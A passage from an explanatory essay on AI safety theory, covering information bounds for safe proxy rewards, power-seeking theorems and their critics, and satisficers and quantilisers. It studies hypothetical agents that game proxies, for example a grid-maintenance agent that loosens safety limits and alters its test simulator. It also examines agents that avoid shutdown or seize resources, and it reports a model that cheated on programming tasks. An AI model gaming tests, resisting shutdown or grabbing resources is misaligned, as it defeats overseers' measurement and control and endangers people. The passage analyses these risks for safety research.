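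Random behaviour is safe in this model because serious harm requires skill. Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid runs as it does today. If it acts at random, it probably can't get a code change accepted.

But suppose the agent is highly competent, and its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce outages and alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. These changes increase both its proxy reward and the risk of a catastrophic blackout. Loosening the limits is specification gaming, while altering the simulator interferes with the measurement itself. Engineers could block either trick once they knew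 about it, but Marklund and colleagues argue there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about $r^*$ a safe proxy must contain. In the simplest version, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. A fraction $p_{\text{safe}}$ of outcomes are safe, and each outcome has a probability $p_{\text{att}}$ of being attainable at all. If the agent is to reach a safe outcome with a probability of at least $v$, the number of bits in the proxy must be at least

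$$\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{p_{\text{safe}}}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-p_{\text{safe}}}\right]$$

The bracketed term grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. The agent may find that this outcome is unattainable, so the designer also has to specify alternatives, about $1/p_{\text{att}}$ of them. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, one in a million is attainable, and $v$ is 0.5. The bracketed term is then about 4 bits and the total about 4 million bits, the size of a small photograph. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. They suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

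These estimates depend heavily on how much the agent can generalise. In the theorem, an agent that learns one outcome is unsafe learns nothing about another that is almost identical. But people give instructions that cover many outcomes at once, such as "no blackouts". Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes are grouped and every outcome in a group has the same reward. They argue that grouping helps little, because if one outcome in a group is unattainable, similar ones probably are too.

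That is plausible for narrow groups, but an expert agent could almost certainly achieve *some* outcome in a group as broad as "the grid keeps working and nobody gets hurt". If each group had a 50% chance of being attainable, the minimum in the example would fall from 4 million bits to 8 bits. The difficulty would then be to ensure that the agent groups outcomes as people would. The theorem assumes that the agent knows the right groups.

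The most important assumption is that the designer fixes the objective in advance and defines it only over outcomes. The theorem doesn't apply to an objective that scores actions directly, for example by how closely they resemble what a person would do, or to an agent that continues to learn what people want. Van Roy illustrates the second exception with King Midas, who lost his food and his daughter after wishing that everything he touched would turn to gold. The story could have ended well if the genie had asked "are you really sure? even food?" before granting the wish.

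The theorem also concerns an agent that maximises its proxy, and training may not produce such an agent. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether a trained model with fixed parameters would behave as if it were maximising an objective over outcomes.

They also show that a limited agent can be useful even with a poor proxy. This agent chooses a probability distribution $P$ over policies to maximise

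$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\text{proxy reward}] - d_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

Here $P_0$ is a distribution over the best uninformed policies, and $d_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far $P$ departs from it. A larger $\lambda$ means stronger optimisation. Marklund and colleagues prove that if some of the uninformed policies turn out better than others, then however little information the designer can provide, some proxy and some $\lambda > 0$ give a better result than $P_0$. They call this Goldilocks' law.

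In the factory, the best setting would correspond to between three and four steps of thinning. The proof shows that a good setting exists, but not how to find it or how much the owners would gain. Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its pretrained version during reinforcement learning, or stop training early.

### Whether most goals favour staying switched on

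An agent could do all this harm without seeking power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give the best-known formal argument that capable agents would tend to seek it. (The lead author is the Turner who later argued that trained agents won't mainly value reward.)

Suppose the factory agent can either let the engineers switch it off or stay on. Once it is off, the factory stays in one state forever. If the agent stays on, it can settle into any of three states: making clips, making staples or standing idle. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four states, and "off" gets the highest reward in six of them. In the other 18, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward stays on.

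Turner and colleagues define the power of a state $s$ as the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total discounted reward the agent can get from $s$ if its reward function is $R$. The formula subtracts the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and rescales the result. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the power of "off" is 1/2. The power of each "on" state is 3/4, because the highest of three such numbers averages 3/4.

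The theorem extends this to any environment where the lasting possibilities after one choice include a copy of those after another. If you rearrange the rewards in every possible way, at least as many arrangements favour the larger set as the smaller one. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best to avoid immediate death. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They also acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

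The result isn't true by definition. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an environment in which one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the move to greater power is optimal for only a third of random reward functions. This can happen because power is an average, so a large advantage for a few goals can outweigh a small disadvantage for many.

### Objections and a partial defence

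Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorem is much weaker than the argument for catastrophe requires. Even if power would help with most goals, it doesn't follow that most agents would pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money is useful for many purposes, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also value fairness and other people's welfare.

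Thorstad's strongest objection is to predicting what an agent will do by counting rearrangements of its values. An agent acts on the values it has. A person who meets an old lady at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Most rearrangements of the person's values would favour a crime, but that doesn't make a crime likely. The count would be good evidence only if training were about as likely to produce one arrangement as another.

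The number of states also depends on how one describes the world. Thorstad imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If real agents would go there, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If they wouldn't, because all the sheep-counting states are much the same to them, then the number of states isn't good evidence about whether they would avoid shutdown either.

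This dilemma is a serious problem for the counting argument, but it doesn't affect Bostrom's informal one. A paperclip maximiser would avoid both "off" and Dreamland because it couldn't make paperclips in either, however many states each contained.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow starts with agents that have random desires and finds that rationality biases them towards, among other things, leaving less to chance and preserving their present desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping options open, but argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

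Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the convergence thesis against both critics. Tarsney defines power as the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. If one position allows an agent to do everything another does and more, an expected utility maximiser with random goals is more likely to choose it. If that position also lets the agent shift the probabilities further in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept at least a small risk to reach it.

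Most real choices involve trade-offs, however, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent can press one of two buttons. The veto button rules out one outcome of the agent's choice and makes the other three equally likely. The boost button gives one outcome of its choice a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. An agent that wants to avoid one outcome and is happy with any of the others will press the veto button. But if it wants one outcome and is indifferent among the rest, it will press the boost button, which gives that outcome a probability of 1/2 rather than 1/3. Which button gives the agent more power therefore depends on its goals.

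These trade-offs matter less if the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Almost any expected utility maximiser would find that attractive, unless it had to give up too much to get it or its prospects were already very good. The thesis predicts much less in a world of many rivals where no agent has a realistic chance of such power. Tarsney assumes throughout that agents maximise expected utility, and doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

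Someone who abandons the counting argument can still argue that training will go wrong in particular ways. Thorstad replies that the known examples of badly specified or misgeneralised goals come largely from simple systems, and that language models understand morality much better than those systems do. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, the model refused and gave sensible reasons.

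This is weak evidence about what a model would do. GPT-5.6 Sol also chose the honest option when Ozer and Nti asked it, but it often cheated on their programming tasks. Thorstad makes the better point that no known example of goal misgeneralisation comes close to the degree needed for catastrophe.

### Five alternatives to the paperclip maximiser

An agent can differ from the paperclip maximiser in what it wants, how far ahead it looks, or how consistently it acts. Not all of these differences reduce the pressure to acquire resources and survive.

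| Agent | Pressure towards resources and survival | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Guards a signal | Remains with a long horizon, weakens with a short one | The signal lasts only as long as the agent can protect it |
| Has a different learned goal | Remains if the goal concerns lasting results, vanishes if it is only a habit | The same means serve most goals about the future |
| Seeks reward within a short episode | Weakens, and vanishes if no gain can come in time | Slow investments don't pay off before the episode ends |
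| Has many goals | Weakens if some goals limit what it will sacrifice for others, otherwise remains | A large enough gain can outweigh any finite concern |
| Is inconsistent | Weakens but doesn't vanish | Long plans fail more often, but changing goals can require the same means |

An agent that guards a signal still has a strong reason to survive, as Ring and Orseau's reward seeker did. It also has a use for resources as long as they make the signal more secure.

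The standard argument doesn't depend on designers getting the goal they asked for, so an agent that learns an unintended goal doesn't refute it. An agent whose goal is to keep its machines running has at least as much reason to prevent a shutdown as one whose goal is to make paperclips. An agent lacks this reason only if it isn't trying to bring about any future state. The agent that learned to run right in CoinRun may have had only a habit of moving right, which would give it no reason to acquire anything.

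An agent that seeks reward only within a short episode has little use for slow investments. If the factory agent cares only about today's reward, and taking over a wire supplier would take a month, it has no reason to begin. At the extreme, an agent in Turner and colleagues' own example that cared only about its next state would show no tendency to keep its options open, as long as the rewards for the different states are drawn independently from the same distribution.

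But if the agent could gain control of extra machines within an hour, it might still do so today. A short episode therefore gives people less protection as agents become faster. The protection may also fail if the agent's score for today can still change tomorrow, since the agent would then have a reason to influence what happens after the episode ends.

Having many goals doesn't necessarily make an agent safe. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, discusses a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which an agent divides resources among regions of the universe. If there is a limit to how much the agent values a region, it will strip that region of resources whenever using them elsewhere would gain more than that limit.

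Similarly, if the factory agent counts an injury as equal to 5,000 clips, that protects the staff while the factory makes about 1,000 clips a day, but not if the agent finds a way to turn the town's bridges into 50 million clips.

Thorstad points out that designers could give people a large weight in the agent's utility function or cap its utility. If the total value of clips could never exceed that of 4,000 clips today, no number of them would justify an injury. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also note that a state can seek power without obliterating all its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about the people living there. These replies work only if the agent learns to care about people and that concern outweighs the largest gain it could make by harming them.

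Inconsistency damages long plans most, because each step is another chance to lose track. Hägele and colleagues measured incoherence in longer attempts, and this would make such plans harder for an AI to carry out, though newer models can complete longer tasks.

An agent whose goals keep changing also has less reason to protect any one of them. But an agent that wants paper clips on Monday and staples on Tuesday wants wire on both days, so it could keep accumulating wire without any lasting goal, unless each day's work used up what it had gathered the day before. An inconsistent agent in charge of a power grid could also still cause a serious accident.

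### Satisficers and quantilisers

Designers could also keep a single goal but stop the agent from maximising it. A satisficer, to use the economist Herbert Simon's term, accepts any option that is good enough. Suppose the factory agent accepts any plan with an expected output of at least 900 clips. Ordinary work produces 1,000, so the agent can choose that. It doesn't need to keep recounting, unlike the agent that maximised the probability of having filled its order.

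Satisficing excludes plans that produce too little, but not extreme ones. A plan to seize the factory next door and make 50,000 clips would also meet the target, so safety depends on how the agent chooses among acceptable plans. If it takes the first one it thinks of, a small change in the order of its search could make it dangerous. If it takes the easiest, it might build a maximiser to do the work. It also has no particular reason to remain a satisficer, because it would meet its target as a maximiser too.

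Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser in 2016 as a safer alternative to a maximiser. It starts with a base distribution $P_0$ over plans, which might describe how likely a human foreman would be to choose each one. It ranks the plans by expected utility, keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction $q$ of the base probability, and picks at random from those in proportion to their base probabilities. No plan can then become more than $1/q$ times as likely as before:

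$$P_q(\text{plan})\le\frac{1}{q}\,P_0(\text{plan})$$

Suppose a foreman is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans. Of these, 999 are harmless and each produce a different number of clips, from 501 to 1,499. The remaining plan melts down the town's bridges and produces a million clips, so a maximiser would always choose it.

| Fraction $q$ | Average output if the plan is harmless | Chance of the disastrous plan |
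|---|---|---|
| 100% (the foreman) | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1,450 | 1% |
| 1% | 1,495 | 10% |
| 0.1% (the maximiser) | – | 100% |

Reducing $q$ from 100% to 10% adds 450 clips to the average harmless output and raises the chance of disaster from 0.1% to 1%. Reducing it further to 1% adds only 45 clips and raises the chance of disaster to 10%. The owners would be better off stopping at 10% or earlier, but to work this out they would need to know how often foremen choose disastrous plans.

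The quantiliser limits extreme plans more strictly than Marklund and colleagues' limited agent. That agent weights each plan by $P_0(\text{plan})\times e^{\lambda\times\text{proxy reward}}$, which has no upper limit unless the proxy reward has one. If the proxy were the number of clips, the plan that produces a million could outweigh all the others even at a small $\lambda$.

A quantiliser's safety depends on its base distribution. If foremen cut corners on safety in 5% of their plans, and those plans have the highest output, a 10% quantiliser will cut corners half the time. Its risks also accumulate when it makes many choices. A 1% chance of disaster each day becomes about a 63% chance over 100 days. The owners could instead have it choose a single plan for the whole period, but the limit on its risk would then be based on the foreman's risk over all 100 days, which is larger than the risk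 on one day.

The quantiliser's other weakness is that it can't easily do things people wouldn't do. Suppose a foreman would think of a brilliant and harmless plan only once in a trillion attempts. The quantiliser is very unlikely to choose that plan unless $q$ is close to one in a trillion, and at that setting it could be up to a trillion times as likely as the foreman to choose a disastrous plan.
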